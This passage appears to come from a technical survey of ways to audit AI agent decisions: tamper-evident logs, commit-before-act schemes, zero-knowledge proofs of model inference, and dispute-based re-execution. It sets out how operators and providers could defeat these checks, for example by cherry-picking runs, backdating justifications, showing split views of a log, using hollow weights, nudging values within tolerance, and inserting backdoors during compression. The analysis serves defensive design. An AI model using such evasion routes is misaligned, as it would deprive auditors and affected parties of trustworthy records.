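The recorder covers messages between agents, approvals by people, and calls to tools. It puts each selected event into canonical form, hashes it, posts the hash, and keeps a certificate that links the posting to details such as the event's type and time. Routine messages can wait for the next Merkle batch, but a payment or a human approval gets its own posting immediately. In Brömme's example, an agent repairs a cloud system after an analyst approves the repair. The log includes the approval and the exact command the agent sent, so an investigator can check whether the analyst approved that command and whether the approval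 came first.

For stricter reconstruction, Brömme recommends that agents send events to an evidence controller instead of writing to the ledger directly. The controller numbers the events and includes each event's hash in the next event. If someone removes event 42, the numbering jumps from 41 to 43, and event 43 still contains the hash of event 42.

Numbering events exposes deletions after capture, but it doesn't expose events that never reached the controller, because they were never numbered. To detect those omissions, an auditor needs an independent list of what should be in the log. For payments from a smart contract, the ledger is such a list, so the auditor can demand a record for every transfer. No comparable list exists for emails to the agent or edits to its prompt.

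Other participants' logs can fill some of these gaps. In Li's proposal, a log entry can name the agents before and after it in a chain of work. If one firm's log records that it handed over a document and the next firm's log has no record of it, at least one log is wrong or incomplete. This doesn't help if the two firms agree to leave out the event.

A record made by the tool is better still, provided someone other than the agent's operator runs the tool. IETF's *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document, not an adopted standard), defines signed receipts for decisions about tool calls. A receipt contains the tool's name, the decision and the time, and anyone with the issuer's public key can check it offline, without a ledger. It omits the contents of the request to protect private data, so it could show that the agent had permission to use the payment tool, but not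 that it asked for 8,000 USDC. If the operator also holds the signing key, he can issue false receipts.

Brömme does not claim that his proposal would establish whether a record is true or whether the capture was authentic, and he leaves identities, authorisation and reliable clocks to other systems. Splitting the controller's signing key among several machines reduces the risk from one stolen key. But if all of these machines belong to the same compromised environment, an attacker may be able to use every share.

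### Committing before acting

SOLPRISM, Mereum's hackathon project on the Solana blockchain, has the agent post the hash of its reasoning before a trade and reveal the text afterwards, because explanations are easiest to invent once the outcome is known. The program recomputes the hash from the revealed text and marks the commitment as revealed if the two hashes match.

A commitment that the ledger places before a trade shows that the committed text existed before the trade, but not that it existed before the agent decided to trade. An agent can decide first, then write a justification, commit to it, and make the trade, and every check will succeed.

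An agent's operator also chooses which traces to reveal. An operator could commit to two traces, one predicting that a token will rise and the other that it will fall, and reveal only the correct one a day later. Mereum puts the transaction fee at about 0.000005 SOL per commitment, which is too low to prevent this. The unrevealed commitment stays on the ledger under the agent's key, and a strict reader could count every unrevealed commitment as a failure. The operator can avoid this by registering a second agent for the other prediction and discarding whichever agent was wrong.

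"Proof of thought", rob-9's prototype for Solana, adds a waiting period and a source of randomness. The agent posts a fixed-size record on the ledger and uploads a trace bundle, which is meant to contain what others need to re-run the computation. It then waits for a set time, the challenge window, during which watchers can re-run the computation and challenge the record, and a cheater can lose a deposit.

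The random value comes from Pyth Entropy, a service that supplies random numbers with a proof that it generated them properly. A record that contains a number first published at 10:00 can't have been complete before 10:00. The record therefore has an earliest possible date as well as the latest possible date set by the ledger. The earliest date applies to the reasoning only if the number was part of the model's input. An operator who attaches the number at the end can combine today's number with last month's text.

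A waiting period also makes missing text a more serious problem. Watchers who can't download the bundle have nothing to re-run, and if the gate approves an action whenever no one objects, an operator can pass the check by withholding the bundle. A safe design has to treat a missing bundle as a failed check.

As rob-9 acknowledges, none of this proves that the reasoning was correct. Re-running a bad decision with the same model and inputs should produce the same bad decision.

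### Whose decision was it?

Vibe Agent Making's *Proving your AI agent made its own decisions* is about the difference between deciding and justifying. Suppose two agents deny an insurance claim, one because its own reasoning led to the denial and the other because a person told it to, after which it wrote a justification. Both logs have timestamps, reasons and valid signatures, and an auditor could study both logs closely without being able to tell which agent made its own decision.

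The post proposes the Cryptographic Proof of Autonomy Protocol, a version 0.1 draft that builds on the publisher's logging software. The agent runs in a secure enclave, and every input passes through a gateway that logs and signs it. Human instructions are logged as a separate entry type, `HUMAN_DIRECTIVE`. The log is a hash chain with regular postings to Bitcoin, and the agent commits to its decision and reasons before it acts. The protocol also records patterns such as response times and typical errors, on the theory that steered agents behave differently. The post acknowledges that a skilled adversary could imitate these patterns and that nobody has yet formally proved the combined design secure.

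If the capture works, such a log can show that a person gave the agent an instruction, and when, which is useful if, for example, a company denies having intervened. Showing that nobody gave an instruction is much harder, because the gateway must be the only way to give the agent instructions. The chain of hashes does not help establish this, so the fund would have to rely on the enclave and on whoever configured the gateway.

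Even a complete log needs someone to interpret it. An operator who wants a claim denied can disguise the instruction by adding a general rule to the prompt that happens to cover this claimant, or by putting it in a document that the agent will read. Both would appear in the log as ordinary inputs. He can also run the agent ten times and submit the one run that ended in a denial, which an auditor could detect from the log only if it includes the other nine.

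The draft distinguishes several levels of autonomy. It describes the lowest, at which nothing outside the agent determined its output at the moment of decision, as "verifiable with hash chains alone". This can't be right, because the steered agent in the post's own example also has an intact chain. A higher level requires that different inputs would have led to a different decision. Testing this requires new runs with altered inputs, so a log of a single run isn't enough.

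The draft also does not prove what the language model did. Proofs for whole language models are still impractical at production scale, according to Vibe Agent Making, so the protocol proves only a fixed decision procedure and logs the model's evaluation that feeds into it. A hidden instruction would most likely affect that evaluation. The log can therefore help show that an operator gave a hidden instruction if the instruction appears in it, but its absence doesn't show that none was given. Even if nobody steered the agent, there is a separate problem of faithfulness, which is whether the written reasons caused the decision.

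### A cheaper log with witnesses

A transparency log can provide this tamper evidence without a blockchain. It is also an append-only Merkle tree, but one organisation runs it and signs each new root. Web browsers use such logs to help expose fraudulent website certificates.

The drawback is that one must then trust the organisation. Fassbender, in an Internet-Draft that proposes anchoring such logs to Bitcoin, notes that a dishonest operator can delay entries, backdate them within limits, and show different versions of the log to different auditors. The last is a split-view attack. For example, the fund might see a log that contains an awkward message while its auditor sees one without it, both with valid signatures.

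Witnesses, outside organisations that check each new root before users accept it, make this attack much harder. The log's operator sends them the root with a consistency proof, a short list of hashes showing that the new tree only adds entries to the old one. transparency.dev's *Can I get a witness network* explains that witnesses who coordinate give all users the same view of the log's history. Under the *tlog cosignature* specification, users can require signatures from a quorum (a minimum number) of witnesses before they trust a proof that an entry is in the log.

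Suppose there are *n* witnesses and the quorum is *q*. Two conflicting roots need 2*q* signatures between them, but only *n* witnesses exist, so at least

2*q* − *n*

of them must have signed both. With five witnesses and a quorum of four, the operator needs at least three dishonest witnesses. With a quorum of three, one may be enough. The calculation also assumes that everyone relies on the same witnesses. If the fund and its auditor rely on separate groups, the operator can show each group a different log without any witness noticing.

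The objection that witnessed logs do the same job more cheaply is therefore mostly right. A fund and an auditor who can agree on five witnesses get much the same protection against later edits, without transaction fees. The ledger's delay, extra software and public exposure are stronger arguments against it than its fees, since batching 1,000 entries can reduce the cost to 50 gas each. Neither method protects against false or missing entries.

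A public ledger has an advantage when the parties can't agree on an operator or on witnesses, as may happen when rival firms from several countries work on one merger. IETF's *Bitcoin-Anchored Temporal Proof* (2026), another Internet-Draft, compares such a ledger with time-stamping authorities, which sign a hash together with the time. An authority's old timestamps stay valid if it closes in an orderly way, but not if it has to revoke its certificate because someone compromised its key. A ledger doesn't depend on a single organisation's key, although somebody has to keep running it.

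### When a contract has to read the record

The other good reason to use a ledger is that a smart contract can act on what is recorded there. If the commitment and the fund's money are on the same ledger, the payment contract can block payment until the agent has committed to a trace. The ledger fixes the order of the two steps, so nobody has to compare timestamps.

The later version of ERC-8263 only publishes commitments as events, which websites and auditors can read but Ethereum contracts can't. The first version had a `verify` function that returned the stored record. To let contracts read the commitments, developers can add a contract that stores them. *ERC-8309* describes a gateway that keeps an index of commitments separately from the ERC-8263 contract.

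In the forum discussion of ERC-8263, a developer called Panini suggested that an escrow contract, which holds a customer's payment until the agent has done the job, could release the money when it finds a valid record, without a human evaluator. TruthAnchor-AI replied that the record should also match the right agent, inputs and model. These checks are necessary, but a record can pass them all and still document poor work.

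TruthAnchor-AI also notes that each registry covers only its own blockchain. An escrow contract on another chain needs a way to import the record, such as a bridge (a service that carries messages between chains) or a proof about the first chain that the second can check, and either one adds another point of failure.

A witnessed log and a ledger can also work together. *Witnessing Sigstore's transparency log from the Ethereum blockchain*, a developer's blog post, describes a prototype for an existing log of software signatures. When entries are added to the log, a contract receives the new root with the operator's signature and a consistency proof. The contract runs on Scroll, a network that relies on Ethereum for security and was 20 to 100 times cheaper than Ethereum when the post was written. An agent log could use the same arrangement, with contracts reading the root while most of the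 data stays off the ledger.

### What a permanent public record gives away

Keeping the text off the ledger protects most, but not all, of its contents. A Merkle proof reveals neighbouring hashes, so the auditor above could use *h*₁ to confirm a guess at the invoice. Each entry therefore needs its own secret random value hashed with it.

The timing of the postings is also public. If an agent posts a commitment just before each trade, its competitors can't read its reasoning, but they can see that a trade is coming. Posting commitments in hourly batches hides the timing of trades better, but then the agent either waits for the next batch or acts before its commitment is on the ledger.

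People may have a legal right to have their personal data erased. In the ERC-8263 discussion, developers agreed that erasure applies to the stored text and not to the permanent hash. If the operator deletes both the text and its random value, outsiders can no longer check a guess at the text against the hash. But the auditor then has nothing to compare with the hash, so complying with an erasure request also destroys the evidence. An operator could use such a request to get rid of an awkward trace.

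## Zero-knowledge proofs of model inference

A matching hash shows an auditor that an agent's log is unaltered, but not that the advertised model wrote the text in it. The auditor could check this by running the model again, but that requires its weights (the numbers produced by training), which many companies keep secret. A zero-knowledge proof of inference (running a trained model on an input) would let the auditor check the output without seeing the weights or repeating the computation.

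### What the prover claims

Let *W* be the weights, *x* the input and *f* the computation that the model's architecture prescribes. The provider first publishes a commitment *C* to the weights. For each output *y*, the provider then proves the following statement:

I know weights *W* that match *C*, and *y* = *f*(*W*, *x*).

The party that makes the proof is the prover. The party that checks it, for example an auditor or a smart contract, is the verifier. Gong, Liu and Li (2026), in *Hollow-LLM Attack*, write the check as

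Verify(*A*, *x*, *y*, *C*, π) ∈ {accept, reject},

where *A* is the public architecture and π is the proof. Three properties define a zero-knowledge proof system:

- **Completeness:** if the statement is true and the prover follows the rules, the verifier accepts.
- **Soundness:** a prover with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Wang (2026), in *NanoZK*, puts this chance at about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ for a model with 32 layers.
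- **Zero knowledge:** the proof reveals nothing about the private data except that the statement is true. Formally, someone without the data could simulate proofs that the verifier can't tell from real ones.

Not every system is zero-knowledge. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a prover whose proofs would leak secret weights after about 20,000 uses, and therefore recommends it for models with public weights. Zero knowledge protects the data only from the verifier, so the provider still reads the prompt, as with any hosted model.

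### From a network to a proof

The provider first commits to the model's weights. In Wang's system, the commitment is the root of a Merkle tree over all the weights, and every later proof must use weights under this root. The commitment has to come first because the verifier tests the prover with random numbers, called challenges, and a prover who could change the weights after seeing the challenges might tailor them to pass. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) therefore fixes the weights at publication, before any proof's challenges exist.

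Next, the developers rewrite the network as arithmetic over a finite field. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) uses the usual kind of field, the integers from 0 to *p* − 1 for a prime *p*, where results wrap around at *p*. If *p* were 97, 10 × 10 would equal 3. Wrapping is dangerous in a proof about ordinary integers because a prover could report a wrong value that differs from the right one by a multiple of *p*. Solberg's *p* is about 2³¹, and a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can already reach 2²⁹. Sable therefore also proves bounds on the numbers that keep every result below *p*.

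Most of the work in a language model is matrix multiplication, and each entry of the result is a long sum. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier check such a sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover claims that the values of

*h*(*a*, *b*) = 2*ab* + 3*a* + *b* + 1,

with *a* and *b* each 0 or 1, add up to 14. (They do: 1 + 2 + 4 + 7.) The prover sends the polynomial

*q*(*z*) = *h*(*z*, 0) + *h*(*z*, 1) = 8*z* + 3.

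The verifier checks that *q*(0) + *q*(1) = 3 + 11 = 14 and picks a random number, say 5. The prover must now show that *h*(5, 0) + *h*(5, 1) equals *q*(5), which is 43. A second round replaces *b* with another random number, say 2, and leaves the verifier with one value to check, *h*(5, 2) = 38.

A prover who claims 15 can't send 8*z* + 3, because it fails the first check, so he has to send another line, such as 9*z* + 3. Two different lines meet at most once, here at *z* = 0, so any other random number leaves him with a new false claim to defend. Solberg draws these numbers from a set of about 2¹²⁴, so the prover's chance of escaping this way is negligible. A sum of 2ⁿ terms takes *n* rounds, so a million terms take 20. The last value depends on the committed data, so the prover opens the commitment at that point to confirm it.

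Besides sums and products, the network uses functions such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. These functions involve exponentials and divisions that take many operations to express in a finite field. Developers therefore put permitted pairs of inputs and outputs in a public table, and the prover shows that every pair in the computation appears there. Wang's tables have 65,536 rows each. Replacing the exact functions with these tables changed perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by less than 0.0001 in the tests.

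The prover can prove a model's layers separately. In Wang's scheme, the prover publishes a commitment to the values passed between each pair of neighbouring layers, and the verifier checks that each layer's output matches the next layer's input. Sanjaya and colleagues link groups of layers in a similar way, so that several processors can work in parallel.

Finally, the prover derives the verifier's random numbers from a hash of the proof so far, a technique called the Fiat–Shamir transform. The prover and verifier then don't need to exchange messages, so a contract can check a finished proof in one transaction. Xia and colleagues list a standard, ERC-7992, for registering models and verifying such proofs on Ethereum. Whether a contract can check a proof often depends on the proof's size. Wang's proofs for a 12-layer model total about 83 KB. Solberg's proof for a much larger model is 134.8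 MiB and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, far too much for a contract. A second, smaller proof could show that the verifier accepted the first, but Solberg has built only part of this system. Until it is finished, somebody has to check the proof off the ledger and report the result, and the fund has to trust that report.

An implementation may also prove less than its protocol specifies. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested a refactored version of the public code for zkLLM, an early prover for language models. They found that altered weights still passed verification because this code didn't tie the weights' values to the claim being proved. A gate that relied on this code therefore couldn't verify which model ran.

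### The model that the proof covers

A proof needs exact arithmetic, but language models normally use floating-point numbers, whose rounding can vary. Developers therefore convert the model to integers, a form of quantisation. The proof then covers the integer model, not the original.

An integer version of a model can differ noticeably from the original. Solberg compared an integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, with the usual 16-bit version on a standard set of texts. The two versions had the same most likely next word at 86.3% of positions, and the integer version's perplexity was 8.3% higher. For two related models, the integer versions scored within 1.7 points of the originals on a general-knowledge test and a mathematics test. The integer version thus seems to be about as capable as the original, although it is not the same model.

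A provider therefore can't answer customers with the original model and prove the answers with the integer version. If each token had an independent 86.3% chance of matching, a 20-token answer would match in full only about 5% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, but a single mismatch makes the proof fail, so the provider has to serve the integer model itself. The auditing firm also needs to run its invoice test on the integer model, because a credential based on testing the 16-bit model doesn't cover the model in the proof.

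Because sampling chooses words at random, an operator can also rerun the agent and submit only the answer he likes. If the fund's agent would approve a doubtful invoice in 1% of runs, 100 runs give him a 63% chance of at least one approval, and he can attach a valid proof to that run.

To prevent this, the random choices must follow from a seed that the operator can't pick. Solberg derives the seed from a number that the client supplies and makes it part of the statement. This works when the client and provider are different parties. If the agent's operator is also the client, a public source of randomness would be safer. The prompt must also be fixed before the seed is known, because adding a space could produce a new answer from the same seed.

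Not all provers cover sampling. Solberg reports that FlashProve, a system from the AI company Anthropic, doesn't check it and accepts a truncated reply as a complete, shorter one. If the reply comes from an agent, the missing text could include an instruction not to pay.

### What the proofs cost

Xia, Xu and Wang collected developers' own figures for several systems in November 2026. The table adds figures for zkPyTorch from Xia and colleagues' earlier survey, ZKTorch from *DiFR* (2025), and Sable from Solberg. The systems ran on different hardware with different precision and security levels, so the table shows orders of magnitude and isn't a ranking.

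| System | Model | What the developers timed | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion parameters | One pass over 2,048 tokens | 0.39 |
| zkPyTorch (2025) | Llama-3, 8 billion | One token | 150 |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama-2, 7 billion | One token | 2,646 |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 270 million | A whole generated text | 0.69–0.94 |
| zkAgent (2026) | GPT-2, 124 million | 512 tokens | 0.30 |
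| Attestable (2026, vendor's blog) | Gemma 4, 31 billion | One request at a time | 0.019 |
| Sable (November 2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | One text of 4,096 tokens | 0.023 |

Some other systems from 2026 are still at the scale of GPT-2, a model from 2019. *Jolt Atlas* (Benno, Centelles and colleagues, 2026) benchmarks GPT-2 and a much smaller model. Wang's figure of 14 minutes for GPT-2 is a projection, since the largest complete layer Wang measured was a sixth as wide as GPT-2's. Sanjaya and colleagues found that an older prover, zkGPT, took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens that the model had processed in 0.09 seconds. Splitting the proof into parts made proving up to 6.84 times faster.

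At 150 seconds per token, a 2,000-token answer from Llama-3 8B would take

150 × 2,000 = 300,000 seconds, or about 3.5 days.

*DiFR* makes a similar calculation for zkLLM. At 803 seconds per pass, 2,000 tokens would take about 18 days, and the commitments would take another 23. The paper therefore calls such proofs impractical.

These estimates assume a new proof for every token, which is unnecessary. A model has to write one token at a time because each token depends on those before it, but once the text is finished, a single pass can compute the model's predictions at every position. The prover then has to show that each prediction, together with the seed, leads to the token that follows. zkLLM's 803 seconds already covers a pass over 2,048 tokens, so the answer would take about 13 minutes plus the time to check the token choices, not 18 days. The 23-day estimate is also wrong because the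 provider commits to the weights once and reuses the commitment.

The correction for zkPyTorch is less certain. A pass over 2,000 tokens involves more work than a pass over one, so proving it takes somewhere between 150 seconds and 3.5 days. Measurements of other provers suggest that much of the work doesn't grow with the length of the text. When Xia, Xu and Wang doubled the input of zkLLM from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, proving time rose by only 42%. In a prover for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), opening the commitment to the weights took about 11.5 seconds whether the input had 64 tokens or 2,048.

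Proving inference over more tokens takes more memory. DeepProve used 60 GB of main memory for 64 tokens and 260 GB for 1,024, with a model of only 270 million parameters. Solberg avoids storing everything by working through the model layer by layer and recomputing values when the prover needs them again. This lets Sable prove inference over 4,096 tokens for a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor.

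Developers' figures deserve some caution. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports 388.3 seconds for zkLLM on a model with 7 billion parameters. Using different hardware and a modified version of the code, Xia, Xu and Wang timed one layer of a model of that size and extrapolated to about 25 minutes, nearly four times as long. Solberg works for a company that develops provers, but it has published its code, so others can repeat the tests.

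Throughput figures can also mislead. According to Solberg, FlashProve handles about 111 tokens per second on a model that has 400 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. But by default each proof covers a window of 1,024 tokens and checks only the next token, so each checked token takes about nine seconds. An optional setting checks every token of a reply, but by a looser standard.

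If Solberg's numbers are right, price and delay are no longer serious objections to using proofs for valuable transactions. A proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents, which is negligible beside a payment of 8,000 USDC, and the supplier can wait a minute and a half for it. The proof still takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the integer model, which would be too slow for ordinary chat. A harder problem is that an operator who rents a commercial model over the internet can't make a proof, because he doesn't have the weights, so the fund depends on the model's provider to offer proofs.

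### Proving only some of the layers

The prover can save work by committing to all the values passed between parts of the model and then proving only a random selection of the parts. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) tested this on TinyLlama, a small open model, with the computation divided into 47 parts. Proving the first and last parts and five random others took 277 seconds, compared with 1,256 seconds for all 47.

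Checking only five of the 45 parts eligible for random selection weakens the guarantee. A provider who cheats in one of those parts has a one in nine chance of being caught. If he does so on 20 separate requests, he has about a 9% chance of never being caught. That risk may deter a company with thousands of customers and a reputation to lose. It does little to protect a fund worried about one large payment, because the cheating would go undetected eight times out of nine and the money would be gone.

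### What a weight commitment leaves open

A commitment to secret weights proves that the provider used the same weights as before, but not that the weights are any good. In the Hollow-LLM attack described by Gong and colleagues, a provider announces a large model but chooses its weights so that most of it does nothing. Some layers pass their input on unchanged, and in others only a small part of the width carries any signal. The provider can then answer customers by running a much smaller model that gives the same outputs, and still produce valid proofs for the large one.

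The proof is still sound, because the committed weights do produce those outputs under the announced architecture. But it doesn't establish how much computation the provider needed, or that the weights resemble those of any known model. Gong and colleagues point to glossaries by Ledger and CoinGecko, two cryptocurrency companies, that describe such proofs as if they confirmed a model's size. The researchers didn't test whether customers could detect a hollow model from its behaviour, and they exclude models with public weights, which anyone can inspect.

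How much a hollow model harms the fund depends on why the fund trusted it. If the auditing firm tested the committed weights on invoices, the hollow model passed the same test a genuine one would have had to pass, and the proof shows that those weights are still in use, which a registry entry and a credential can't show. The fund has overpaid for computation, but the test results still apply. If the fund chose the model for its advertised size, the proof gives it no reason for confidence.

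When a model's weights are public, anyone can compute the commitment from the published file and compare. But people often run a compressed version made by a third party, and they then need to know whether that version comes from the original. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most-downloaded collections of such files on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 qualified. In none of the 198 had the publisher recorded enough information for an outsider to recreate a file bit for bit.

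This result mostly reflects missing records. The file format has no field for the software environment that produced the file, so no file could have passed that part of the check. Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight files from four better-documented collections. They failed using only the published information, but after they supplied two undisclosed settings, seven of the eight matched exactly on one common type of processor. Publishers could fix much of the problem by recording a few more details.

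Until they do, someone who inserts a backdoor while compressing a model can sign the result just as validly as an honest publisher. An inference proof wouldn't reveal the backdoor, because it would correctly show that the backdoored file produced the output. Even exact re-creation wouldn't expose a backdoor that was already in the original weights, because an honest conversion reproduces it. Solberg converts Sable to an integer model with a program that always gives the same result, so anyone with the public weights can derive the committed model.

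### Proving a rule instead of a model

A much smaller proof can show that an output obeys a rule, regardless of what produced it. Suppose the fund wants to enforce its 10,000 USDC limit and its list of approved suppliers while keeping payment amounts and the list private. It publishes the Merkle root of the list, and the agent's operator proves that a committed payment request satisfies the rule.

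He shows that the amount *a*, in whole USDC, and the difference 10,000 − *a* can both be written with 14 binary digits, which means both are between 0 and 16,383. An amount of 8,000 passes because the difference is 2,000, but 12,000 fails because the difference, −2,000, wraps around in the finite field to *p* − 2,000, which is far too large for 14 digits. Checking *a* itself prevents him from using a negative amount. To show that the supplier is on the list, he proves a path through the Merkle tree, which takes ten hashes if the list has about 1,000 names.

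Wang estimates that one SHA-256 hash adds about 25,000 constraints (elementary equations that the prover must satisfy), so the ten hashes need roughly 250,000. Proving a single pass through GPT-2 in one piece takes more than a billion. The rule check is about 4,000 times smaller, and the gap widens for larger models because the rule stays the same.

The small proof only checks the limits, so it would be valid even if no model had run. The inference proof shows that the right model produced the request, but that request could still be to send 50,000 USDC to a stranger. A fund that wants both guarantees needs both proofs, and they must refer to the same request.

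The contract can often enforce the rule without a proof. If the amount and the supplier's address are public, as they are in an ordinary USDC transfer, the contract can compare them with the limit and the list directly. A proof also cannot establish whether an invoice is genuine. The operator can prove only a related fact, such as that the invoice carries a valid signature from the supplier's key.

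## Re-running the model and penalising wrong results

Optimistic verification avoids the work that a zero-knowledge proof adds to every answer. The provider that runs the model posts its answer with a deposit, and the contract accepts the answer unless someone re-runs the model and successfully challenges it within a set time. Security then depends on whether anyone checks and on how much a provider would lose if caught cheating.

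### From a posted answer to a lost deposit

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes such a protocol for neural networks whose weights are public. Suppose the fund's agent runs one of these models on an invoice *x*, and the answer *y* is a recommendation to pay 8,000 USDC.

1. Before any request arrives, the model's owner posts two Merkle roots, *r*₁ for the weights and *r*₂ for the list of operations that make up the network. An operation is a step such as one matrix multiplication.
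2. The provider runs the model and posts H(*r*₁ ‖ *r*₂ ‖ H(*x*) ‖ H(*y*) ‖ *m*), where *m* describes the hardware, the software and the length of the challenge window. A deposit backs this claim.
3. Until the window closes, anyone who has the weights and the input can re-run the model. If nobody objects, the answer becomes final.
4. A challenger who gets a materially different result puts up a deposit of his own, and the contract freezes the provider's.
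5. The two parties narrow their disagreement down to a single operation.
6. Either the provider proves that its result for this operation lies within a permitted error, or a small committee re-runs the operation and votes. The loser forfeits money, and a successful challenger receives a share of it.

On an Ethereum test network, posting the claim used about 226,000 gas, as much as eleven ordinary transfers. A dispute used about two million more gas.

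### Finding one wrong step in a billion

A contract can't re-run a whole model, but it can check one small step, which the provider and challenger find by bisection. Suppose the computation has a billion steps. Both parties agree on the starting state, because the commitments fix the input and the weights, but they disagree on the final state. The provider posts a hash of the state after step 500 million. If the challenger's hash matches, the error is in the second half. Otherwise, there is an error in the first half. Either way, the half they still need to search has an agreed start and a disputed end, so they can divide it again.

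After *k* rounds, 10⁹/2ᵏ steps remain. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, 30 rounds are enough to isolate one step, which the contract executes itself. Lying about a halfway state doesn't help the provider, because the false state becomes the disputed end of a shorter stretch.

Cutting the stretch into eight pieces per round instead of two reduces the 30 rounds to 10, but the provider then has to post more hashes each time. Yao and colleagues also use much larger steps, counting a whole matrix multiplication as one. Their test networks therefore have only 1,000 to 5,000 steps, and halving takes 11 to 13 rounds. During a dispute, the challenger did between 0.39 and 1.24 times as much computation as one pass through the model requires. A language model makes a new pass for every token, so the parties would first have to find the earliest disputed token, which adds 11 rounds for a 2,000-token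 answer.

The Arbitrum Foundation points out that the same procedure already secures Arbitrum One, a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum. Those transactions give exactly the same result on every computer, but language models usually don't.

### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again. The order of addition therefore matters:

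(1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 = 0

1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) = 1

Floating-point addition is not associative, so the result of a sum can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum among many small units and combines their partial results. The order depends on the type of GPU and on the kernel, the program that carries out the operation. It also depends on the batch size, the number of requests the server handles at once, which changes with traffic.

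The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores is chosen, and every later token is then based on a different text. *DiFR* cites an experiment by He and Thinking Machines Lab in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different texts, even though it always chose the highest-scoring token rather than sampling at random.

If the parties compared exact hashes, a challenger could find a mismatch in many honest runs. Bisection would then lead the contract to a harmless rounding difference, and the provider would lose its deposit because it used a different GPU from the challenger.

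### A tolerance for each operation

Yao and colleagues therefore accept any result that is close enough. During a dispute, the challenger picks the first part of the network whose output differs from their own result by more than the allowed tolerance.

They calculate one tolerance from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. Each addition changes its result by at most a fraction *u*, which is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ in the 32-bit format. If *s* is the exact sum of *n* numbers and *ŝ* is the computed one, then

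|*ŝ* − *s*| ≤ γ(|*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ|), where γ = (*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*).

For 4,096 numbers, γ is about 0.00024. This is the worst case, in which all the rounding errors have the same sign. If the errors are independent and average to zero, the factor falls to roughly 4*u*√(*n* − 1), or 0.000015, which is sixteen times smaller. The researchers prefer this tighter bound, although it is not guaranteed. It holds with 99.93% confidence for each sum, and one operation can involve thousands of sums.

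The researchers set a second tolerance by measurement. They ran each model on four types of GPU, recorded how far the results of each operation differed, and multiplied the largest differences by three. For language models, the measured differences were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the calculated bounds. But this tolerance can't be derived from arithmetic alone, so enforcing it requires a committee with an honest majority. It can also be unfair to a provider whose new hardware produces rounding outside the measured range.

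To test both, the researchers acted as a dishonest provider and used an optimiser to nudge the model's internal values, within the tolerances, towards a different output. Up to 2.4% of attacks on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded under the tighter version of the calculated bound, and up to 12.6% succeeded under the worst-case bound. Under the measured tolerance, none of 1,250 attempts succeeded on any of three models. The 1,000 honest runs produced no false alarms.

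The zero is less reassuring than it looks because the attacks rarely tested the case that matters most to the fund, where another token is a close runner-up to the model's first choice. For example, the model might only slightly prefer "refuse" to "pay". The tests ranked the vocabulary by how far each token was behind the first choice and drew targets at random from each fifth. Even the closest fifth contains thousands of tokens, so hardly any targets were close runners-up.

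The failed attacks on Qwen3-8B in that closest fifth still shifted the gap between the two tokens' raw scores, called logits, by 0.77 on average, and by 2.05 when the researchers tripled the tolerance. A gap of 0.77 makes one token about 2.2 times as likely as the other, and a gap of 2.05 makes it 7.8 times as likely. If shifts of this size are also possible for close runners-up, a provider could turn a moderately confident "refuse" into "pay" without leaving the permitted range. Yao and colleagues suggest fixing a tie-break rule in advance for tokens with nearly equal scores, but this would help only when the gap is small enough for the rule to count it as a tie.

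### Making every run identical

Bit-exact inference needs no tolerance, because every honest run gives the same bits. Re-running the model would then reveal even a single altered value, and bisection could compare plain hashes.

Reproducing a model's results is feasible on one fixed type of machine. According to *DiFR*, He and Thinking Machines Lab removed much of the variation with kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size. *API-TAIL* (2026), TokenRhythm Technologies' method for auditing model providers, uses deterministic kernels and processes one text at a time, and its scores are bit-for-bit identical when an auditor repeats the calculation. Deterministic software settings needn't slow the model much. Yao and colleagues measured a delay of 0.3%, though their settings don't make different GPUs add numbers in the same order.

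Agreement across different GPUs requires libraries that fix the order of every sum, such as RepOps, which an earlier dispute protocol called Verde uses. Yao and colleagues object that such libraries give up the chip makers' optimised kernels and take considerable engineering, but they are defending a rival design. Integer models, like the one in Solberg's prover, avoid the problem because whole numbers have the same sum in any order. For a decision about money, a somewhat slower model that anyone can reproduce exactly seems preferable to a fast one with a disputed margin of error.

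As with inference proofs, the random seed still has to come from someone other than the operator.

### Same seed, almost the same tokens

The seed can also make ordinary floating-point runs comparable. Many inference programs choose a token by adding random noise to every token's score and taking the highest total. If the checker knows the seed, he can generate the same noise. He then feeds the prompt and the finished answer through his own copy of the model and calculates, for each position,

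δ = (highest total) − (total of the token that the provider reported).

When the provider and the checker choose the same token, δ is zero. In the tests reported in *DiFR*, this happened for over 98% of tokens in honest runs. A small δ suggests a rounding difference, while a large one means the checker's model would clearly have chosen a different token. The provider's only extra work is to use the agreed seed and sampling method.

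Averaging δ over enough tokens reveals whether a provider is running a cheaper version of the model. The test detected 4-bit quantisation, which stores each weight in 4 bits, within 300 tokens with an AUC above 0.999, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Compressing only the model's memory of earlier tokens to 8 bits is a milder change and took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one of the three models, the average failed to reveal a slight change in temperature, which controls how randomly tokens are chosen, when the provider and checker used different GPUs.

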